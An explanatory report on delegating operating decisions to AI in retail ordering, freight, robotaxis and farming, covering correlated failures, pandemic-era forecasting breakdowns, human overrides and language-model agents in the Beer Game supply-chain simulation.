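# AI control of supply chains, transport and farming: how delegated decisions can fail together

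## What is handed to AI in freight, transport and farming, and how such systems fail

AI control of supply chains, transport and farming means using software to make routine operating decisions, such as how much stock a shop orders, which lorry carries it and by what road, how a taxi drives, where a tractor plants and when a field gets water. Some of this software is decades old and follows fixed rules. Some of it learns patterns from past data, and a small but growing part runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. How safe any of it is depends partly on whether a person has to act before a decision takes effect, and partly on how many shops, vehicles or farms rely on the same program, supplier or signal.

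### Advice, approval and delegated control

A supermarket that orders milk can give software three different amounts of authority.

- Advice: the software forecasts that the store will sell 400 litres tomorrow, and the manager decides what to order.
- Approval: the software writes the order, and nothing goes to the dairy until the manager confirms it.
- Delegated control: the software sends the order itself, and the order stands unless someone cancels it.

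Systems that need approval and systems with delegated control behave differently when nobody is paying attention. If the manager is ill, a system that needs approval orders no milk, and the empty shelf soon reveals the problem. Under delegated control, the software keeps ordering whatever quantity it has calculated, even if that quantity is wrong. The distinction can blur in practice. A manager who confirms 2,000 order lines with one click each morning can formally reject any of them, but people are often poor at monitoring automatic systems.

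Stock forecasting and reordering happen at all three levels. In freight and public transport, routing software assigns loads or passengers to vehicles and orders the stops, usually with a dispatcher who can overrule it. On farms, the most common form of delegated control is automatic steering. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service describes this as satellite positioning that guides tractors, harvesters and sprayers with minimal involvement from the farmer. The farmer still sits in the cab and can take the wheel. Other farm software varies the amount of seed or fertiliser across a field, and irrigation controllers open valves based on a timer or a soil-moisture reading. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, but its operator provides remote assistance, meaning staff elsewhere who respond to requests from the vehicle without steering it.

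Three generations of software do this work. The oldest runs on rules and arithmetic. If a shop sells 20 cartons a day, waits three days for a delivery and keeps 15 in reserve, the software reorders when stock falls to 75. Route optimisation is similar. A program searches for the cheapest plan that meets limits a person has set, such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Machine learning replaces the fixed "20 a day" with a forecast based on past sales, weather and holidays. A language-model agent can also read a supplier's email, plan several steps and operate other programs to carry them out.

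In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe a design of this last kind, which they tried out with a large supermarket chain. Separate agents handle forecasting, stock, purchasing and contact with suppliers. Several specialised models each answer the same question, and a central model compares and merges their answers. Even in this ambitious design, a manager must approve the result before any supplier order or replenishment plan goes out. They also note that most AI in retail still consists of isolated tools, such as demand prediction.

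Each generation of system fails in a different way. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time it meets the same conditions, and an engineer can find the faulty line of code. A learned forecast can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because conditions no longer match the data it was trained on. A language-model agent may act differently on two occasions even when the facts are the same.

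### How widely firms and farms use it

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who is surveyed. *Rewiring the Supply Chain for What's Next* (Miller, 2026) describes a survey of more than 500 supply chain leaders, run in December 2025 by the trade association MHI and the consultancy Deloitte. A third of the organisations used AI for demand forecasting and stock, 27 percent to automate operational decisions, 26 percent for routes and logistics, and 24 percent for purchasing. About 28 percent used no AI.

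The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses suggests more limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that about 18 percent of US firms used AI, and that distribution, production and sourcing were among the functions least likely to involve it. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), which draws on the same survey, put use below 10 percent in both agriculture and transportation, although the survey excludes farms.

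Firm size explains part of the gap. The Census figure weights all firms equally, while half of MHI's respondents had annual sales above $50 million. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting firms by number of employees raises the share from 18 to 32 percent. Both surveys probably also miss older ordering and routing software that managers do not think of as AI.

Language-model agents with real authority are even rarer. Food Logistics' *AI Deemed Most Disruptive Technology in Supply Chain* reports that 38 percent of organisations are piloting agents and 11 percent are using them in production. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17 percent were redesigning their processes around AI immediately.

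Delegation has gone much further in driving and farming, though only for a narrow task in each. Oh reports for Sherwood News that Google-owned Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the United States, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 less than two years later. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that the company has roughly 4,000 cars, working in 15 cities as of September 2026, and wants five times as many. Those are company figures and reported plans, but the state regulator's data also point to a large service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according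 to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026).

Farms have used automatic steering for more than two decades. The USDA Economic Research Service found it on 5.3 percent of US corn acres in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016. By 2023, 52 percent of midsize farms and 70 percent of large crop farms used it, according to figures from the same agency reported in WLJ's *Precision ag use increases with farm size* (2025). The technology is mostly satellite positioning and control engineering, with little machine learning. It belongs here because the farmer has delegated steering to a machine that depends on a signal neighbouring farms also use.

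### The case for delegation

Road safety is the best-measured argument for handing decisions to AI. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent lower, or roughly 840 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95 percent lower. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury collisions with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404.

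The company publishes these numbers itself and has an interest in them, but they come with a rate and a comparison group that others can examine. Baidu's safety claim is weaker. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November 2026 that robotaxis have a safety record about ten times that of human drivers, which is hard to assess without knowing which crashes he counted or which drivers he compared. His statement that road crashes kill more than a million people a year is better supported.

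Saving labour is another reason to hand work to automated systems. Workforce shortages and related problems affect 90 percent of supply chain organisations, according to MHI figures reported in Food Logistics. Half of the farms with automatic steering cited saved labour time as a reason for adopting it, as did 77 percent of farms with milking robots, according to USDA findings relayed by the trade publisher Informa Markets. Steering in straight lines for fourteen hours is also tiring, and people do it badly towards the end.

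Speed is another reason to delegate. Software can recalculate every order every night for a chain with hundreds of shops and thousands of products, which staff could not do, and less food is thrown away when orders are smaller and more frequent. *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions by 2031*, published by Food Logistics, quotes Gartner analyst Julia von Massow, who expects AI to improve "the consistency and speed of decisions" about disruptions as well.

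The financial gains are less certain. *AEM Releases Updated Report on the Benefits of Precision Agriculture* claims that precision farming has raised annual US crop production by 5 percent, but AEM represents companies that sell the equipment. In August, Gartner (2026) reported that 55 percent of chief supply chain officers were unclear about the return on their AI investments, even though AI accounted for 67 percent of their digital spending. The returns may still be good, but many firms are delegating decisions before they know what they gain.

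Together these points make a serious case, which is fairly judged by comparing the software with the people who would otherwise do the work. Human drivers get drunk, and human buyers rely on guesses. Their mistakes happen every day across thousands of places and attract little notice. A passenger stuck in a halted robotaxi is also better off than one injured in a crash. However, a crash rate counts events one vehicle at a time, so it doesn't measure how many vehicles might fail together.

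### One thousand vehicles, two worst cases

In a correlated failure, many units fail at the same time because they share a cause. Light bulbs in a house burn out one by one, but they all go dark at once when the main fuse blows.

Suppose a city depends on 1,000 vehicles, and each is out of service 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, from causes such as flat tyres and worn brakes, about 10 are out at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 3. The chance that 100 or more are out at once is less than 1 in 10^62.

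Now suppose that every failure comes from one shared cause, such as a central server. All 1,000 vehicles are out together 1 percent of the time, about three and a half days a year, and none are out otherwise. The average is still 10 vehicles out, but the standard deviation rises to about 100. A yearly report of average availability would show 99 percent for both fleets.

Real fleets fall somewhere between the two. If nine-tenths of the downtime comes from independent faults and one-tenth from the server, an inspector on an ordinary day will find about nine vehicles out and conclude that vehicles in the fleet fail independently. But server faults will also stop all 1,000 vehicles for nearly nine hours a year.

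Spare capacity works only when failures are independent, in which case 25 spare vehicles would cover the shortfall more than 99.99 percent of the time. If the failures share a cause, spares that run on the same server stop along with the rest. A shared cause can also affect many companies at once if they rely on the same or similar models, a condition known as algorithmic monoculture.

### Brittleness and tight coupling

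One common trigger for correlated failure is brittleness, which means that a system performs well in familiar conditions but much worse in unfamiliar ones. A commuter who has memorised only one route is faster than a visitor with a map until the road closes. When a whole fleet runs one program, every vehicle has the same weakness, so one unfamiliar condition can make them all fail together.

*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (Сега, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active work zones. Waymo then limited freeway rides in every market where it offered them. Regulators don't ban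 all human drivers from freeways when some drive into roadworks, but restricting a whole fleet is reasonable when its cars share a program, because the others may make the same mistake. Such restrictions also reduce service across the fleet at once.

A fault spreads further when systems are tightly coupled, meaning the links between them have so little slack that nobody can stop the fault in time. If a traveller's first flight is 40 minutes late, they will miss the second with a 30-minute connection but easily catch it with a three-hour one. In supply chains, swings in orders also tend to grow as they pass from shop to factory, which is called the bullwhip effect.

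In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around tight coupling, which was already an engineering term. The book grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow sorted systems by their coupling and their interactive complexity. A system is tightly coupled when its steps cannot wait or be reordered and it has few reserves of supplies, equipment and staff. It is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts another. Perrow argued that in a system with both tight coupling and interactive complexity, small faults will occasionally combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called such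 accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

He also saw a dilemma for management. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs drilled, centralised responses, and an organisation struggles to provide both. Extra safety devices help less than expected, because each adds parts that can interact.

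Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin offered the best-known counter-evidence. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found that constant training and overlapping checks kept accidents very rare for long periods. Perrow also gave no scale for complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. His theory covers only part of the subject of this report. He distinguished accidents caused by interactions between components from plain component failures, and a server outage that stops a thousand vehicles is closer to the failure of a single, very large component.

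Operators, though, largely choose how tightly coupled their systems are. A warehouse that holds two weeks of stock can keep running through a week without its ordering software, but it would run out if it held only two days' worth. Good forecasting lets a warehouse run on two days of stock, and much of the saving comes from holding less.

### Fallback and safe stop

A fallback is another way of doing the job when the automated one fails, including the people, skills and equipment it needs. A paper map in the glovebox is a fallback for a dead phone if someone in the car can read it. Gartner (2026) predicts that 60 percent of supply chain disruptions will be resolved without human intervention by 2031, but it tells firms to plan for failed autonomous decisions and for rapid human intervention. Supply & Demand Chain Executive reports that Gartner also advises limiting full automation to low-risk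 decisions for now. Keeping a fallback means paying trained people who have time to spare, and firms often delegated the work to cut that expense.

When a driverless vehicle cannot continue, its built-in first response is to halt, which is called a safe stop. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. A lift also halts when it detects a fault, which protects the people inside but puts the shaft out of use.

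Stopping is usually the right behaviour for a single car on a quiet street, but it works badly when many cars stop at once. Suppose that 20 staff can each clear one stopped vehicle in 15 minutes. If failures are independent, typically 10 vehicles are stopped at once, and all of them are moving again within 15 minutes. If all 1,000 vehicles in the fleet stop together, the same staff need 12.5 hours, and they have to reach the vehicles through streets that the vehicles are blocking.

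## Retail ordering algorithms in the 2020 pandemic

In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, shoppers in many countries emptied the shelves of toilet paper, flour and hand sanitiser within days. Shops relied on forecasting programs trained on years in which nothing similar had happened, so the pandemic severely tested how well the programs handled unfamiliar conditions. The harm from a bad forecast depends on the order it leads to, which can be calculated from the forecast with simple arithmetic.

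### From past sales to an automatic order

The simplest forecast is a moving average. The software averages daily sales over a recent window, such as the last 7 or 28 days, and uses the result as its estimate of tomorrow's demand. Machine-learning models also rely mainly on past sales. The forecast then goes into a formula for the reorder point, the stock level at which the software places an order:

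reorder point = (daily demand × lead time) + safety stock

Lead time is the number of days between placing an order and receiving it, and safety stock is a reserve for days when people buy more than usual. For the shop described earlier, which sells 20 cartons a day, the reorder point is (20 × 3) + 15 = 75 cartons.

The reserve of 15 comes from a second formula:

safety stock = z × σ × √(lead time)

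Here σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, and z reflects how often the manager will accept running out. If demand follows a bell curve and each day is independent of the last, a z of 1.65 means stock lasts until the delivery arrives 95 percent of the time. With a σ of 5 cartons, the formula gives 1.65 × 5 × √3 = 14.3, which rounds up to 15 cartons. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, recommends that retailers forecast a range of demand as well as a single number when they set this reserve, and notes that researchers have rarely studied how to do so in retail.

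The reorder point determines when to order, and a separate rule sets the quantity. Suppose this shop orders a week's forecast demand, 140 cartons, each time. Under delegated control, that order goes to the supplier without anyone checking it.

### When demand triples

Suppose demand jumps to 60 cartons a day just as stock reaches 75. The software orders 140 more, due in three days. The shop sells 60 cartons on the first day, 15 on the second and none on the third. Shoppers wanted 180, but the till recorded only 75, an average of 25 a day, so a forecast based on those sales barely rises. Statisticians call such data censored, because they leave out demand the shop could not meet. The safety stock hardly helps, since 60 cartons a day is eight standard deviations above the old average.

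Now suppose the shop finds extra supplies and sells 60 cartons a day for a week. The seven-day average reaches 60, and the reorder point rises to (60 × 3) + 15 = 195. Sales then drop back to 20 a day because households have full cupboards. If stock falls to 195 on the last evening of the rush, the software orders a week's supply at 60 a day, or 420 cartons. By the time they arrive, the shop has sold another 60 and holds 555 cartons, nearly four weeks' supply. Before the rush it typically held no more than 155.

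If the forecast instead averages the last 28 days of sales, it reaches only 30 by the end of the rush, far too low while people are stockpiling, and stays there for three more weeks after sales return to 20. Shorter windows respond faster to both lasting and temporary changes, but no window length can show which kind a change is. The supplier, meanwhile, receives an order for 420 cartons instead of the usual 140, which is how the bullwhip effect begins.

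During the panic buying, a commentary on the trade site RetailWire warned that replenishment software might treat the rush on toilet paper as a real trend and raise orders just as demand fell.

### What went wrong in spring 2020

The best-known figures come from Instacart, an American delivery company whose workers pick groceries from other companies' shops. Its model estimates the probability that each item is on the shelf, so that the app can suggest replacements for items likely to be missing. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that a metric of the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 percent, starting in mid-March, and had recovered to about 85 percent by 9 June. If the metric is the share of correct predictions, errors rose more than fivefold and were still about twice as common in June as before the pandemic.

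These numbers show how quickly a model's predictions can get worse when shoppers change their habits. They don't mean that a third of groceries were missing, and the model did not order any stock. Instacart later acknowledged that its model design had struggled to keep up with fast-changing shop inventories, which it attributed to supply disruptions and labour shortages.

The pandemic also disrupted the forecasts used to stock shelves. The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains* reported in April 2020 that the pandemic had thrown off the program Walmart used to predict how many nappies and garden hoses to stock. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*, analytics directors from several industries said they had paused their machine-learning demand forecasts. One manager said the company's automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros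 very well."

Other errors were harder to spot. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of shoppers who visited supermarkets less often but bought more each time. A program that chooses promotions could wrongly attribute the larger purchases to the promotions and recommend repeating them. Models of online grocery demand had a similar weakness, because their data came mostly from city dwellers who were comfortable with technology, while a much broader group had begun to order online.

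Inside Logistics' *Pandemic puts paid to demand planning* uses a benchmark covering more than $200 billion of consumer goods to estimate the overall damage. Errors in demand planning rose by 20 percent and extreme errors by 33 percent, while service levels, roughly the share of orders that suppliers fill, fell from 99 to 83 percent. The benchmark's publisher, e2open, sells supply chain software.

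Poor forecasts explain only part of that fall in service. The University of South Florida put demand for some goods at six to eight times normal consumption, and few factories could have met that even with a perfect forecast. Saarinen, Loikkanen and colleagues (2020), at Aalto University in Finland, describe grocers facing sudden, simultaneous shocks to demand and supply. A shelf could be empty because the software ordered too little, the supplier had nothing to send or the lorry had no driver.

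Some automated systems reportedly did well. Adulyasak and colleagues cite research crediting AI-based planning with a 50 percent increase in the in-stock rate for essential products at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, in February 2020. *How Tops Markets Is Powering Through the Pandemic* (Strailey, 2020) reports that the American grocer credited both computer-assisted ordering and joint planning with its partners for leaving it better prepared for a second wave. The article is weaker evidence because it carries a "Sponsored By" label.

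Independent research on individual retailers was scarce. When Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022) updated their review of retail forecasting in *Post-script*, they could not find any published work in September 2021 that focused on how Covid affected individual retailers. They suspected that retailers' forecasters had been too busy to work with academics. Much of the evidence that forecasts failed therefore comes from interviews and company figures, which establish that forecasts got worse but seldom show that a bad forecast led to a bad order.

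### How firms adapted

Instacart had trained its model on several weeks of records of items that workers found or failed to find. It cut this to at most ten days and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, according to Vanian. The model then had less data to learn from, but the data was more recent, the same trade-off as between the 28-day and seven-day averages. Instacart later replaced the model with one that makes predictions in real time.

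Many firms turned to simpler methods. Managers told MIT Sloan Management Review that they used moving averages or just looked at what they had shipped the day before. These methods forecast less well in normal times, but staff could easily see why a number had changed. One consumer goods company used its hurricane models, which came from a period when people were also stockpiling.

Cleaning the sales history took more judgement. Fildes and colleagues advised retailers to mark some sales figures as invalid, including zeros from closed shops and empty shelves, and panic purchases just before a product ran out. Some of the remaining sales were real but unlikely to recur, such as the huge response to promotions on olive oil. Others, such as purchases of face masks, might be the start of a lasting change. Forecasters had to tell these apart while the pandemic was still going on.

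Adulyasak and colleagues suggest a way to keep using older data. Analysts split the history into the period before the pandemic, the episodes of panic buying and the steadier period afterwards. They then mix random samples from the earlier periods with the recent data, test the resulting model and adjust the proportions until it performs well enough. The older data is still useful because many habits survive a crisis, such as buying buns with hot dogs.

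Retailers could also cap how many items each customer bought. A cap makes stock last longer, and it works best early, while there is still stock to share out. Software that detects unusual sales can give managers time to impose one. Instacart built a tool for shops to report their limits, and used it to track limits at more than 25,000 stores.

### Should people override the software?

Overriding the ordering software in 2020 carried its own risk. Rudi Leuschner, a professor of supply chain management at Rutgers University, said in Marketplace's *Grocers are scrambling to face another pandemic panic* (2020) that retailers were relying on human intuition. In the same report, Julie Niederhoff of Syracuse University warned that people tend to overcorrect, so shops might end up with too much stock.

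The best evidence on overrides comes from a randomised experiment at an American car-parts retailer, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). The retailer used a program that flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular shops. Its buyers, whom the paper calls merchants, could overrule the program and keep a product on the shelf, and did so more than half the time. These decisions were about whether a shop should stock a part at all, although the experiment is sometimes described as a test of automated reordering.

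The company wanted to know whether its buyers overrode the program out of pride or because they knew something useful. For each product, the experimenters randomly assigned shops to follow either the program's recommendation or the buyers' decision, so a difference in profit could reasonably be attributed to the overrides. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

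Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. Buyers did worse than the program on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range, but their overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent on products new to the market.

According to George Mason University's account, the buyers had an advantage because they had information the program didn't. A new part has no sales history for the program to learn from, but buyers can ask their contacts at manufacturers. During a car's warranty period, dealers handle replacement parts and order them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows which parts are failing before independent shops see any demand.

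Choi, Forker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate study of a car parts retailer. They report in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* that managers overrode 48 percent of stocking recommendations in one product category. In 38 percent of all decisions, managers overrode the model when they probably should not have, which implies that nearly four in five overrides were mistakes. In about another 10 percent of decisions, they missed a chance to improve on the model. Their judgement was more valuable for new products and products with volatile demand.

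Incentives caused some of the errors. When managers overrode the model for company-owned shops, they chose to stock less than it recommended only 7 percent of the time. For independently owned shops, they did so 37 percent of the time, which matched the wishes of owners who were careful with cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. Supermarkets may have similar problems. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) examined a chain whose managers could depart from automated order advice, and proposed that they might do so when their incentives differed from the software's aim of minimising costs. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), which reported a field experiment on automated reordering, found that managers postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it did not.

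It is reasonable, up to a point, to apply the result for new products to March 2020, when even toilet paper had no relevant sales history. Buyers had information the software lacked if they knew that a supplier was about to run out or that a city was about to close its restaurants, but those who had only seen the same empty shelves as everyone else might well have overcorrected. The car parts trade also differs greatly from groceries, since its stock turns over about once a year.

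The number of forecasts also limits how many people can override. Hanesbrands, a clothing manufacturer, had more than 100,000 machine-learning models forecasting demand for its products. Spending one minute on each would take a person about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. The company instead ran reports to pick out unusual results, and began running them weekly or more often rather than monthly, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. This lets a small team concentrate on the products where human judgement is most likely to help. In a pandemic, though, a large share of products look unusual at the same time, and the list of exceptions can grow too long for the team to check.

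Fildes and colleagues thought it dangerous to abandon models altogether. A product's seasonal pattern might stay the same even when its overall sales changed, so a planner could correct the sales level and keep the rest of the forecast. They also suspected that when firms combined a model's forecast with a planner's judgment, the weights they gave each were far from ideal.

### Whether better models adapt faster

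Forecasting methods have improved since the first lockdowns. When Fildes and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, they judged the evidence for machine learning weak. By 2021 they had concluded that it beat traditional methods when a single model was trained on the sales of many products. Nearly all the leading entries in M5, a forecasting competition using Walmart data, worked this way. But the top entry beat exponential smoothing, a decades-old method that averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight, on only 58.5 percent of product and store combinations.

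The competition measured accuracy on sales data that ended in 2016, so it provides little evidence of how well these models forecast when demand changes suddenly. Sharing one model across many products could help, because a rush that starts in one city or category can inform forecasts for others, but it also gives all those forecasts a common source of error.

Tests on pandemic data gave some encouraging results. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) compared forecasts for a distributor's most popular items in Bosnia and Herzegovina before and during the first 12 months of Covid, and found little change in accuracy. But popular items are among the easiest to forecast, and results for a whole year can hide a few weeks of very poor forecasts in spring. e2open (2021), which sells the technology, claimed that AI and real-time data cut forecast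 error by 32 percent.

Forecasting models can also use data from outside the shop. *DemandLens* (2025) describes one that included Covid statistics. Deaths tracked changes in demand more closely than case counts did during the early lockdowns, but case counts became the better predictor later, as people reacted less to news of deaths. The link with demand was also stronger in places that enforced lockdowns strictly. A model that had learned in April 2020 to rely on death figures would have needed retraining before the pandemic ended.

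## AI agents running a simulated supply chain

Each ordering program that misjudged demand in 2020 worked for a single retailer. But a shop's order is its supplier's demand, so if every firm in a chain delegates its ordering, each program has to respond to what the others have just done. Researchers have studied this by having language-model agents play the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that is easy to repeat and harms nobody. In one set of experiments, the agents ran the chain at a much lower average cost than students did, but with the same agents and the same demand, the cost was sometimes more than twice the usual amount.

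### How the Beer Game works

Four firms form a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each buys beer from the next, except the factory, which brews it. Each week, the player running each firm decides how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. An order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two weeks to come back, so a retailer that runs short waits at least three weeks for any extra beer it orders. A case in stock costs its owner $0.50 a week. A firm that cannot fill an order still owes the beer, and each case of this backlog costs $1.00 a week. The players try to keep the total cost of all four firms low.

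Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see the orders that reach them and their own stock. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), which simulates the game with language-model agents, treats this uneven information as the core constraint.

In the standard version, customer demand changes only once, from 4 cases a week for the first four weeks to 8 a week from then on. Suppose each firm orders what its customer has just ordered, plus any increase in that order since the week before, so that its reserve keeps up with the new rate. If the customer's order falls, the firm subtracts the decrease.

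| Week | Customers want | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 68 |

In week 5 the retailer sees demand rise from 4 cases to 8 and orders 8 + 4 = 12. In week 6 the wholesaler sees the retailer's order rise from 4 cases to 12 and orders 12 + 8 = 20. The distributor then orders 20 + 16 = 36, and in week 8 the factory brews 36 + 32 = 68 cases for customers who want 8. By then the distributor has stopped ordering. This is the bullwhip effect, and it can happen even when each firm responds fairly sensibly to the only number it can see.

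Shortages make the bullwhip effect worse. If the distributor has 12 cases in stock in week 7 and receives its usual 4, it can ship only 16 of the 20 that the wholesaler ordered. It owes the other 4, which costs it $4 that week. Seeing a short delivery, the wholesaler may order the missing cases again, even though they are still due to arrive. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue, who ran the game with human players, traced part of the effect to this habit of giving too little weight to goods already on order.

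The usual measure of the effect compares how much orders vary at neighbouring firms. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as stock managers, uses a ratio of this kind. If the variance of the wholesaler's orders is five times that of the retailer's, the ratio is 5, and anything above 1 counts as a bullwhip. If demand varied at random from week to week and orders could fall below zero, the rule in the table would give a ratio of exactly 5 at the retailer. The ratio rises to 6.6 at the wholesaler and reaches 7.8 by the factory, because an unusually large order tends to come just before a small one, and the next firm's rule exaggerates the change. After four firms the variance is 1,921 times that of customer demand, so the typical swing in brewing is about 44 times that in customer purchases.

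### Agents against students

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) reported that language-model agents could play the game with costs up to 67 percent lower than human teams'. In May 2026 the same researchers followed this with a longer, more technical set of experiments, in which they raised the best reduction to about 80 percent and examined how much the agents' results varied.

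Each of the four firms had its own agent. Every week the agent received a short text listing the firm's stock, its backlog, the order that had just come in, the last order it had placed and its last delivery, along with the costs and delays. The agent had to reply with the number of cases to order.

The human benchmark came from more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played in teams in 2024 and 2025. The average team's costs over 20 weeks were $3,207. Older models did far worse without help. GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged $11,743. GPT-5 mini, which works through a problem before it answers, averaged $2,142, a third less than the students. Llama 4 Maverick did about as well as GPT-5 mini, and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family averaged $728. A spending cap and a weekly report of customer demand lowered the Qwen agents' average to $652, about 80 percent less than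 the students' average.

It is not entirely clear which model achieved this, because the paper's discussion names Qwen-3 4B but its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older and smaller model. Both are tiny by current standards, so achieving a low cost in this game doesn't seem to require a large model.

The 80 percent also overstates the gap between the agents and a typical team, because a few very expensive games raise the students' average. Five of the eleven teams spent $1,091 or less. GPT-5 mini on its own did worse than the median team, which spent $1,735. The best team spent $695.50, only slightly more than the best agents averaged. The researchers left out a twelfth team, whose costs reached $208,920. Including it would have made the agents look better by comparison and shown how badly people can play.

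### The same agents, the same demand, a different bill

The agents' results can also vary widely between runs, which an average doesn't show. To measure this variation, the researchers had each set of agents play the 25-week game 30 times with identical demand and instructions. The last row of the table shows Qwen-3 4B after the extra training described later.

| Agents | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
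|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | $952 | $1,353 | about $124 | 13% |

The paper's discussion of these results puts the variation at 26 to 45 percent, but its own figures for Llama give 52 percent (2,103 ÷ 4,026).

People vary as well. The student teams that played 25 weeks averaged $6,739, and the worst team included in that average spent $14,755, far more than any of these agents. But a manager can find out which of two human buyers is erratic and watch that person more closely. That isn't possible with 30 runs of one program, because the run that ends at $8,644 starts with the same model and instructions as all the rest.

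The researchers call what they found agent bullwhip: the growth, up the supply chain and over time, of differences between repeated runs of the same AI agents facing the same demand. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders change from week to week within one game. For agent bullwhip, one picks a single week and compares it across many games:

Ψ = (variance across runs of a firm's order in week t) ÷ (variance across runs of its customer's order in week t)

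Agent bullwhip is present when Ψ is above 1. Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The retailer's variance is 0.67 and the wholesaler's is 10.67, and dividing the second by the first gives a Ψ of 16. A similar ratio is a firm's variance across runs in one week divided by its variance the week before, which is above 1 while the runs are drifting apart.

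With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 were almost the same in every run, while the wholesaler's differed visibly and those of the distributor and factory differed more. Each firm's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks went by. The delays explain much of this. A few extra cases in week 3 change the stock that the agent reads about in week 6, which changes its next order and, a week later, what its supplier sees. Practice within a game did not help, even though the agents received feedback on their costs.

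### Demand or decisions?

Orders vary partly because customers do and partly because the agents are inconsistent. The researchers separated these with a standard identity from statistics:

variance of orders = variance due to demand + variance due to decisions

The demand part is how much the average order varies from one possible course of demand to another. The decision part is how much orders vary between runs with the same demand, averaged over the possible courses of demand.

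Suppose a season is equally likely to be calm or busy. In a calm season the agent orders either 6 or 10 cases, at random, and in a busy one either 14 or 22. The average orders for the two seasons are 8 and 18, which have a variance of 25. The variances within the seasons are 4 and 16, which average 10. The total is 35, which is also the variance of 6, 10, 14 and 22. Better knowledge of the season could remove at most 25 of the 35.

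A further experiment held customer demand at exactly 4 cases a week in every run, so any difference between runs had to come from the agents. Orders still varied between runs, modestly at the retailer and more at firms further up the supply chain.

The researchers also worked out a simplified model of how the decision part builds up. Let θ be the number of weeks of forecast demand that a firm tries to cover, and λ the weight its forecast puts on the latest order, between 0 and 1. Each firm then multiplies the variance it receives by at least

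Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

The rule in the first table has θ = 1 and λ = 1, so Γ is 5. This is the exact ratio for the retailer and a minimum for the firms further up. Smoothing the forecast is a textbook remedy for the bullwhip effect. With λ at 0.2, Γ falls to 1.44, and over four firms the variance due to demand grows by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 1,921.

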